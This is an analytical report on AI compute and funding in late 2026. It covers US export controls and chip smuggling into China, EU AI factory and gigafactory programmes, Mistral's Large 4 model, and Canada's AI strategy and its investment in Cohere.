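The United States has barred the sale of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. It opened an exception in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had presumed that it would refuse a licence. It now judges each application, under the conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

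- The chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000. This is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000.
- The chip's memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Sales to China may not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States, and may not delay American orders.
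- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that banned users can't reach the chips remotely.

Because of the testing rule, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States, where a 25% tariff applies. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

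Beijing then delayed the imports. By early March Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s for China and paused production to wait for import approvals, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

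There is no official count of H200s sold. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, but this covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not just the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). At about $27,000 each, the price the press reported when sales opened, $2.4 billion would buy at most 90,000 H200s. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments, but didn't say why or for how long.

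### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, often in South-East Asia. On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule closed much of this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

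The threshold equals about 750 H200s. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take that many chips more than four years at full speed, so a developer that stays under the threshold can't train a frontier model there. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media. This exemption helps ByteDance run TikTok but not train its models.

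BIS also says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. The effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how well it can trace who owns a data centre's customers.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

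The researchers estimated the same quantity from both ends of the smuggling chain. At the supply end, they listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for false or failed cases, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. This gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

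At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who import directly. This gave about 700,000 chips. They repeated both calculations many times with randomly drawn values for each uncertain number, then blended the results, giving more weight to the supply side. The middle value of the blend is closer to the higher figure because each set of results includes a few very large values, which pull it up.

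Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. If 200,000 of the alleged chips really arrived, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at 10%.

Two cases also make up about 90% of the supply-side list. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. In the other, a Singaporean company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The missing chips may not all have gone to China.

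Other estimates are in the same range, but they rely on some of the same evidence. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 online listings for controlled chips and acknowledged that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable. Epoch AI's market model takes its ranges for sellers and sales from that work, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents starts from it. Customs data provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of those servers may contain no AI chips, but the gap is hard to explain without smuggling or serious recording errors.

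### What Chinese factories can make

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI cards in China in 2025, or 41% of all those shipped there, according to the research firm IDC. Huawei made about half of them, followed by T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. The Chinese companies' share of computing power was smaller than 41%, because most of their cards are less powerful than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The world is adding perhaps 30 million H100-equivalents this year, and Nvidia supplies over 60% of them, so Huawei's output would be around 700,000 at most. That is roughly enough for one developer to stay within a year of the frontier.

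*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a very generous scenario in which Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is selling more chips and each generation is far more powerful.

Huawei's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines. It prints fine circuits by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. This has kept it at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Huawei relied largely on a stock of TSMC-made processors in 2024 and 2025, and forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them.

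High-bandwidth memory is now the tighter limit. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese makers are still learning to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

Huawei's chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted in 2025 that they had many defects and were spread across many developers, so few developers had enough for a large training run. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips that year, then went back to Nvidia's for training. Huawei has since built a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, but it has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

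### Is money or hardware the limit?

The leading companies are limited by hardware. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent spent less than it had planned in 2025 and blamed the supply of AI chips. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that the controls allow, according to CNA, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is almost three times the entry price. In late October, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the black market, three times as much as a year earlier and more than buyers short of money would pay.

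China's plentiful electricity helps a little. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its chips and does about 1.7 times as much computing as an Nvidia rack with 72, while using roughly four times the power. China can supply the power, but the system also needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

Good engineers and efficient designs such as DeepSeek's sparse attention get more out of each chip. Because Chinese laboratories publish many of these methods, American developers can use them too, on much larger stocks of chips. Releasing models openly also saves the developer computing power, but the developer earns little from people who run the models elsewhere. These strengths have kept China within a year of the frontier, but it still needs chips.

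Beijing has caused part of the shortage itself. In July, officials told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese chips to run their models, according to a report by The Information cited by CNA. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would give one developer most of what it needs to stay within a year of the frontier. Letting them in would increase the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in the spring by about a fifth. It would also take orders away from Huawei, whose chips China would need if Washington reversed its policy again.

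If both governments lifted their restrictions, Chinese companies would soon be limited by money instead. The four biggest American spenders invest more than $200 billion a quarter, while Alibaba invests $7.5 billion and already spends more cash than it earns. ByteDance and Tencent could afford to work near the frontier, but not at the American leaders' current scale.

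## The European Union and its member states

Unlike Chinese companies, European companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, but none can afford nearly as many as a frontier developer uses. The European Union (EU) also has its own computing programmes, so control of AI development is split between Brussels, 27 national governments and a few companies.

### Does Brussels want AGI?

Ursula von der Leyen, head of the EU's executive, the European Commission, said in 2025 that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that she now expected this to happen in 2026. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

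The EU has not launched an AGI programme. The European Commission came closest in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which described AGI as the direction frontier models were heading and proposed very large data centres to train the next ones. The plan set no date or budget for AGI itself. France, Germany and the Commission have also announced a Frontier AI Initiative, but Negele and colleagues found it unclear how they would carry it out.

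European leaders have since disagreed on strategy. In September 2026 senior EU leaders favoured building applications on foreign models over competing to build the most advanced models, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*, which relays reporting by Politico. In November the German government announced that it wanted at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030. Officials in both camps talk mostly about sovereignty, a goal a country can have without wanting AGI, since it means only that Europe shouldn't depend on foreigners for essential technology.

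### EuroHPC and the AI factories

Most EU money for AI computing passes through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU, national governments and private members that dates from 2018. It usually buys a supercomputer in four steps:

1. The EU sets aside money in its seven-year budget.
2. EuroHPC invites countries to host a machine.
3. The host country, sometimes with partners, promises to pay roughly half the cost.
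4. EuroHPC orders the machine, and researchers and companies apply for time on it.

The JUPITER supercomputer, at Jülich in western Germany, cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. JUPITER's roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, are about 3% of what a one-gigawatt site could hold. Scientists also use it for climate modelling and other research.

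An AI factory adds staff, data and training to a supercomputer so that start-ups and small firms can use it for AI. By July 2026 EuroHPC had 12 supercomputers and was helping to set up 19 AI factories, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), a promotional article that repeats official figures. The EU and national governments have put roughly €2.6 billion into the factories, with each side contributing about half. That money is spread over 19 sites and many small users.

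### The gigafactories

Gigafactories are meant to be much larger and are funded differently. EuroHPC opened the call for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. A consortium of companies and public bodies first has to raise the full price of a site, which the Commission puts at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. The EU and the participating governments promise to buy computing time once the site is running, but they don't pay towards construction. Their promise gives the consortium a guaranteed customer to show its lenders.

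The EU will contribute at most 17% of the cost of an AI gigafactory's computing equipment, and national governments have to at least match that contribution, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). So far the EU has committed €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which governments haven't agreed on yet.

| Programme | EU money | National money | Private money hoped for | Spent or built by late 2026 |
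|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | About €1.3 billion | About €1.3 billion | Little | 19 set up or under way |
| Gigafactories | €1 billion committed, €4 billion unconfirmed | At least the same | €20 billion or more | Nothing built, no winners chosen |
| InvestAI | €50 billion, including some national money | Part of the €50 billion | €150 billion | No separate total |

InvestAI's €200 billion is the largest figure and the least certain. Von der Leyen announced the plan in Paris in February 2025, saying it would mobilise that amount for AI. Companies and investors had just pledged €150 billion of this over five years, and may have planned to spend part of it anyway. The Commission said the first public money would come from existing EU programmes. The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, so adding their €30 billion to the €200 billion would count that money twice.

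Bidders have been slow to commit. The deadline was first 12 November, then 3 December for the large sites, and EuroHPC has now extended it to 30 December for one of the two categories, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and sites are supposed to open within 18 months of the selection, so none is likely to train a model before the second half of 2028.

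The main worry is that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to industry sources in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a summary of an investigation by the news site The Reporter. The sources also object to a rule that each site must split its capacity equally between training and running models, because customers want about 30% for training and 70% for running. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics.

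EuroHPC is responding to weak demand by letting hyperscalers be early customers. Open Future points out that their services on the site may then be exempt from its sovereignty conditions, although the programme is meant to reduce dependence on such companies. The chips will also be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get them.

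### One gigafactory against one gigawatt

Suppose a gigafactory costs €5 billion, or $5.75 billion at $1.15 to the euro. A site with one gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, so the gigafactory would have roughly 130 megawatts:

5.75 ÷ 44 = 0.13 gigawatts

Owning and running a gigawatt for a year costs $8.5 billion to $9.9 billion, and 13% of that is $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. **One gigafactory would therefore cover about a tenth of the entry price of $12 billion a year.**

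Public money would cover 23% of the site's total cost. The 34% that the Commission quotes applies only to computing equipment, which makes up about 68% of a site's cost, or €3.4 billion here. The EU would promise 17% of the equipment cost, about €580 million, and national governments would match it, for a total of €1.16 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $270 million a year, or 2% of the entry price.

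Together, the seven sites would cost about €30 billion and have just under 0.8 gigawatts of power capacity. A European laboratory with all seven to itself would still have less than the gigawatt on which the entry price is based, and EuroHPC wants the sites to be in at least seven countries and to serve companies, universities and public offices.

Germany's research ministry describes each site as having more than 100,000 AI processors. That many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would need about 180 megawatts and cost around $8 billion. Consortia will have to either spend well above the Commission's minimum or wait until the second phase to reach that many processors, and EU funding for that phase isn't certain.

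### France and Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the EU's best candidate for a frontier developer. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, rejects the idea of AGI, and told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of it was about "creating God", which he didn't believe in. But Mistral says it is committed to building "the world's most capable models", so its work resembles that of a company pursuing AGI. France also has AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's start-up, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. LeCun wants to build AI with human-level abilities, but he also dislikes the term AGI.

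Mistral released a preview of its latest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the parameters on 29 October. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Le Chonk is Mistral's nickname for the model. Mistral trained it from scratch, so it passes the check on who did the pre-training.

The run was small. It took two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, as Newstream's *Evropská AI se dere vzhůru. Mistral novým modelem dotahuje čínskou špičku* reports, or 3,800 by Maier's count. At 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for each chip, that gives

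4,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

at full speed, and about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in practice. That is a fifth of a 10<sup>26</sup> run. Renting the chips for two months at $5 an hour would cost about $29 million. Mistral used its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, which its vice-president of science called "a fraction of what all the competitors use", according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

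#### Is Large 4 near the frontier?

Artificial Analysis gave the preview of Mistral's Large 4 a score of 38 on its Intelligence Index, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Xiaomi's model cost $0.13 per test task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at its normal price.

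Mistral then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning. It reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41% in the final version, just ahead of the 40% scored by China's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Companies choose which results to publish, but the improvement is plausible because Mistral had done little reinforcement learning before the preview.

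If China's best models are still about eight months behind the American ones, Large 4 is probably about a year or slightly more behind the American models in general ability. In coding, it may be within the one-year limit. Negele and colleagues put Europe's lag at six to 12 months in 2025, and the Epoch AI index put France's at about 14 months at the end of that year. France is therefore close to the limit but probably outside it, and a good release could bring it back within a year for a few months.

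#### Who pays for Mistral

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Mistral calls this the largest share sale to investors by any European technology company. The money would pay the entry price for about three and a half months. Anthropic raised about 24 times as much when it went public.

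South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. The Dutch company ASML, which led the previous one, invested again, as did Nvidia and several American funds. The public investors included Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank; Luxembourg, which bought shares directly; and the Scaleup Europe Fund, a co-leader of the round that has the Commission as a founding investor. None of these investors runs the company. Mensch says that most of its investors are in Europe, and he expects to list its shares there eventually, but not in 2026.

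Mistral expects its annualized recurring revenue to pass $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*. That would be a twelfth of the entry price, before the company's other expenses.

Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the first target would cost about $9 billion, two and a half times the September funding round. Mistral and a partner are investing €1.2 billion in 23 megawatts for 2027 at a former paper mill in Borlänge, Sweden. To help pay for the rest, Mistral sells computing time in advance. According to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM, the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts and two others have bought multi-year units from data centres that Mistral hasn't built.

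#### French public money

The French government has put about €2.5 billion into its national AI strategy since 2018, mostly for research, training and start-ups. In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, nearly all of it private money that investors said they would spend on data centres over several years. The total includes €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. It would cover ten years at the entry price, but investors would own most of the sites and could rent them to anyone.

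French companies are spending less. The telecoms group Iliad has committed €3 billion to AI infrastructure, and its cloud company, Scaleway, leads a French gigafactory bid, according to TelecomTV's *Iliad’s Scaleway bangs the digital sovereignty drum*. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37% of Europe's AI compute by 2031 if the announced projects go ahead.

### Germany

Germany has the largest economy in the EU but no general-purpose AI model near the frontier. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known AI developer, stopped competing on large language models in 2024 and turned to helping customers use AI. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg is among the world's leading developers of image models, but these are not general-purpose.

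In its November 2026 plan, the German government promises to make the country a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. The plan's main aims include industrial uses and the three European laboratories. If those laboratories have to train frontier models, they will need three times the entry price, or about $36 billion a year. Mensch welcomed the ambition but said that no country could achieve this with a national strategy.

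Germany has spent mostly on research and shared supercomputers such as JUPITER, and it wants at least one AI gigafactory. In November 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a €1 billion AI cloud in Munich, with up to 10,000 chips for industrial customers. No large German developer aims at AGI, so Germany is building an AI industry but not pursuing AGI, though that could change if its plan is funded.

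### Other member states

Several governments pay for language models, mainly because American ones work less well in their countries' languages. Spain funds ALIA, trained at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Poland funds PLLuM, and the Netherlands funds GPT-NL, which has a budget of €13.5 million. OpenEuroLLM, a joint project covering all the EU's languages, has a budget of €37.4 million, less than 0.4% of one year's entry price. These projects can be useful to schools and public offices, but they are not close to the frontier.

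Spain is also bidding for a gigafactory, through a consortium that includes its government, the Catalan government, Santander and Telefónica. Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia and three partners want to spread theirs across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

Foreign companies are planning much bigger sites in Finland. Google plans to invest at least €13 billion there in 2027 and 2028 and has contracted for up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant until 2049, according to FrenchWeb's *En Finlande, GOOGLE sécurise le nucléaire qui alimentera son développement dans l'IA*. The French company Sesterce plans a €10 billion campus for a customer that it describes only as one of the world's two leading AI laboratories, according to Helsinki Times' *French firm Sesterce plans €10 billion AI data centre in Finland*. If both projects go ahead, Finland may host more of the pursuit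 of AGI than France does, but foreign companies would control it.

### Why a rich economy spends so little

The entry price of about €10.4 billion is less than 0.1% of the EU's annual economic output of about €18 trillion, and about 5% of its annual budget. Europe can afford it, at least for the first few years, but the money is spread across sources that are hard to combine.

ASML and the German software maker SAP, the EU's most valuable technology companies, together bring in roughly €20 billion of operating cash a year. The entry price is half of that, far above the affordability test's limit of one-fifth, and neither company plans to build a frontier model. Europe has no company like Google or Tencent that can fund one with profits from another business.

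Investors could fill the gap, as they did for Anthropic, but European capital markets are split by country. Companies face different tax, insolvency and securities rules in each, and households keep much of their savings in bank deposits. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, estimated in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that €300 billion of European savings goes abroad every year, mostly to the United States. EU start-ups get about 6% of the world's venture funding for AI, according to Negele and colleagues. Tech.eu's *September 2026's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2026) reports that all European technology companies raised €15.8 billion that month, which was unusually good, and that 46% of it went to Britain. Mensch calls this a balance-sheet problem and says Europe has the talent.

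The price of electricity matters less than politicians often suggest. Draghi found that European industry paid two to three times as much for power as American industry. For a one-gigawatt site, that difference would add $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion to a yearly cost of about $10 billion. The extra cost is still a handicap for a company choosing where to build, though Google's Finnish contract shows that parts of the EU have plenty of clean power.

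American cloud companies also have about 70% of the European market. When a European firm rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, its payments help fund data centres and models that compete with Mistral's. European data centre builders lease much of their new space to the same three companies, because a long contract with one of them pays back the investment sooner. Reserving space for European AI developers would be risky, because those developers may not exist in ten years.

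### ASML, and the argument for aiming elsewhere

ASML is the EU's strongest source of leverage, because nobody can make leading AI chips without its machines. In theory, Europe could offer continued supply in return for guaranteed access to chips and frontier models. Negele and colleagues doubt that it could push very hard for such a deal. The Dutch government controls export licences, ASML's machines contain American parts, and a threat to withhold them would hurt Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States. Refusing to sell would also reduce the income of ASML, one of Mistral's largest shareholders.

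Many Europeans think the EU shouldn't be in this race at all. Most of the economic gain from AI may go to those who use it well, and Europe has strong manufacturers, hospitals and public services that could use it. A year-old model is good enough for many of those jobs, and others will pay for the training. The German search engine Ecosia, for example, switched from Mistral to Chinese models, which halved its costs and performed better overall. Spending the price of entry on a second-rate copy of Claude would be a poor use of public money, and that price may triple within a year.

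Mensch calls this approach "a complete trap", because the United States and China could restrict access to their models. The United States did so in June 2026, when an export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks, as Nolan recounts. Open-weight Chinese models reduce this risk for now, because nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital has already downloaded. They don't help if their developers stop releasing new ones, or if users suspect that someone has trained a model to leak their data.

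The advocates of applications are probably right about most of the economy, and Mensch is right about defence, cybersecurity and other uses where losing access for three weeks would be serious. Europe would need good models of its own for those, though not necessarily the best. Whether it also needs AGI depends on how soon anyone gets there. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and warn that investing too early and losing access could each be very costly. They want the Commission to order a report like Draghi's on which abilities Europe can buy and which it has to control. Some researchers go further and propose a joint international laboratory.

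### The verdict

France is the hardest case to classify because Mistral rejects the term AGI. But the company trains general-purpose models from scratch and tries to match the best ones, so "trailing" describes France better than "building an AI industry".

| Country | Who aims at AGI | Lag of best home-trained model | Money spent | Who controls the work | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
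| EU institutions | Nobody; the Commission wants European frontier models | None of their own | About €2.6 billion on AI factories, with national governments | EuroHPC and the host countries | Building an AI industry (December 2026) |
| France | Mistral and AMI Labs aim at very capable general systems but reject the term | About a year or slightly more (October 2026, rough estimate) | Well below the entry price; Mistral raised €3 billion in 2026 | Domestic companies with foreign shareholders | Trailing (December 2026) |
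| Germany | No large developer | No recent general-purpose model near the frontier | About €500 million on JUPITER, half of it from the EU | The state and domestic companies | Building an AI industry, with plans for frontier laboratories (December 2026) |
| Other EU members | No large developer | Far behind; mostly models for national languages | Tens of millions of euros on models | Governments and universities; foreign companies own the largest planned data centres | Building an AI industry; Finland may soon host the pursuit (December 2026) |

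## Canada

Canada appears on most lists of AGI contenders for two reasons, neither of which shows that anyone there is trying to build AGI. The first is that scientists working in Canada developed much of the method behind today's models. The second is Cohere, a Toronto company that is taking over Germany's Aleph Alpha. Fortune (2026) lists Cohere and Mistral among the few prominent companies building large models outside the United States and China.

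### Forty years of research money

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), founded in 1982, is a research charity that gets much of its money from governments. It pays scientists at different universities to work together on long-term questions. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with its support, when most AI researchers had a low opinion of neural networks. In 2004 CIFAR funded a small programme on neural networks, which Hinton led and which included Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and Yann LeCun.

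In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a yearly contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on two gaming graphics cards, and it got about 15% wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

In 2003 Bengio's group trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text, the central task in pre-training. In 2014 it introduced attention, which lets a model pick out the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is producing. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is built around attention.

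Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, moved to the University of Alberta in 2003. So people in Canada contributed heavily to both stages of training a frontier model.

A national institute has grown around each of the three researchers: the Vector Institute in Toronto (Hinton), Mila in Montréal (Bengio) and Amii in Edmonton (Sutton). They do research, train students and advise companies. None of the institutes has the computing power to train a frontier model.

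### What Ottawa has promised

Canada adopted the world's first national AI strategy in 2017 and put CIFAR in charge of it. Most of the money went to the three institutes and to five-year research posts. Later commitments shifted towards computing power and companies. The amounts are in Canadian dollars, each worth about 71 US cents.

| Announced | Commitment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | C$125 million | Five years |
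| 2021 | Second phase of the strategy | C$444 million | Ten years |
| April 2024 | Budget 2024, including C$2 billion for computing | C$2.4 billion | Mostly five years |
| November 2025 | Public AI computing in Budget 2025 | C$926 million, of which C$800 million was earlier money | Five years |
| June 2026 | AI for All, the new national strategy | C$2.3 billion | Five years |
| October 2026 | Shares in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | In stages |

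The C$2 billion for computing became the Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. It set aside up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. Cohere received the first award, of up to C$240 million, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The money supports a C$725 million project that gives Cohere computing power in a new Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

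Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, lists the largest items in the AI for All strategy as C$700 million for a Compute Access Fund, C$500 million for a fund to invest in technology companies and C$500 million for regional projects. The Compute Access Fund has the same name as a C$300 million scheme from 2024, so some of the money may not be new. The law firm Gowling WLG puts the whole strategy at C$2.7 billion in *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). On 15 October the government announced C$500 million for AI (MobileSyrup, *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding*, 2026). This may be one of the two C$500 million items announced again, so adding it to the total could count the same money twice.

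All the amounts in the table are promises. Only the 2017 strategy has run its full term, so only its C$125 million can safely be treated as largely spent. Canada's public accounts list federal payments by recipient each year, so they are a better guide to actual spending than the announcements.

The government's aims are mostly economic. AI for All is meant to create 250,000 jobs in five years and raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government also promises a national supercomputer by 2031, but none of these targets requires AGI.

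### Cohere

Cohere is the clearest result of Canada's research funding. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was an intern at Google when he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. His co-founder Nick Frosst was Hinton's first hire at Google's Toronto laboratory, according to The Peak.

Cohere sells to businesses and governments that want to keep their data under their own control. A bank or a ministry can run the company's models on its own machines, even ones without an internet connection. Cohere's main product, North, is a workspace where employees hand routine tasks to AI agents.

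Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the company's slogan is "ROI over AGI" (ROI is return on investment), according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). Frosst has said that it is time to stop chasing AGI (Balakrishnan, *Cohere's Nick Frosst says it's time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence*). He also doubts that adding more computing power to language models would produce it.

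Cohere designs its models around what its customers can run and, unlike Mistral, doesn't try to match the world's best models. Its Command A models need only two chips, and Frosst says Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. Gomez says the company builds its models from scratch, so they would pass the check on who did the pre-training.

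Canadian models are probably well over a year behind the frontier, because even Mistral's Large 4, the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, was about a year behind in October 2026. This evidence is indirect, and a small model built for business tasks can do them well without scoring well on a general index.

#### Who owns it

Cohere announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion ($5 billion) on 29 October 2026, which would value it at C$35.7 billion. It had previously raised about $1.6 billion in total, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that Cohere wouldn't disclose how much investors had already committed, though its chief financial officer said they had committed "most of it".

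The lead investor is Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets and a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, which is putting in $600 million. Under the merger, agreed in April, Aleph Alpha's owners receive about 10% of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. The merger was in its final stages at the end of October. The new Cohere will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

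Ottawa is buying C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere through a state-owned company, the Canada Development Investment Corporation. The payments depend on milestones, and the main ones include jobs and revenue, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. In return, Cohere promises to keep its Canadian headquarters, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit C$1.7 billion to computing in Canada by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

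The AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the deal gives the government a seat at the table. He hasn't said what percentage the government will own, but C$1.6 billion is about 4.5% of C$35.7 billion. Ottawa can't outvote the other shareholders with a stake that size, so its influence depends more on the milestones.

Cohere says it plans to use the new money to build computing infrastructure for training "frontier-level enterprise models" (Cohere (2026)). Its Canadian computing pledge of C$1.7 billion ($1.2 billion) is modest for that purpose. At $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 27 megawatts, less than 3% of the gigawatt on which the entry price is based.

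### Sutton's plan for an agent that never stops learning

The clearest pursuit of AGI in Canada is in Edmonton. In 2023 the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) announced that Richard Sutton would work on AGI with Keen Technologies, a Texas company founded by the video game programmer John Carmack. Sutton stayed in Alberta. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, which he wrote in 2022 with his colleagues Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, had set out the research programme.

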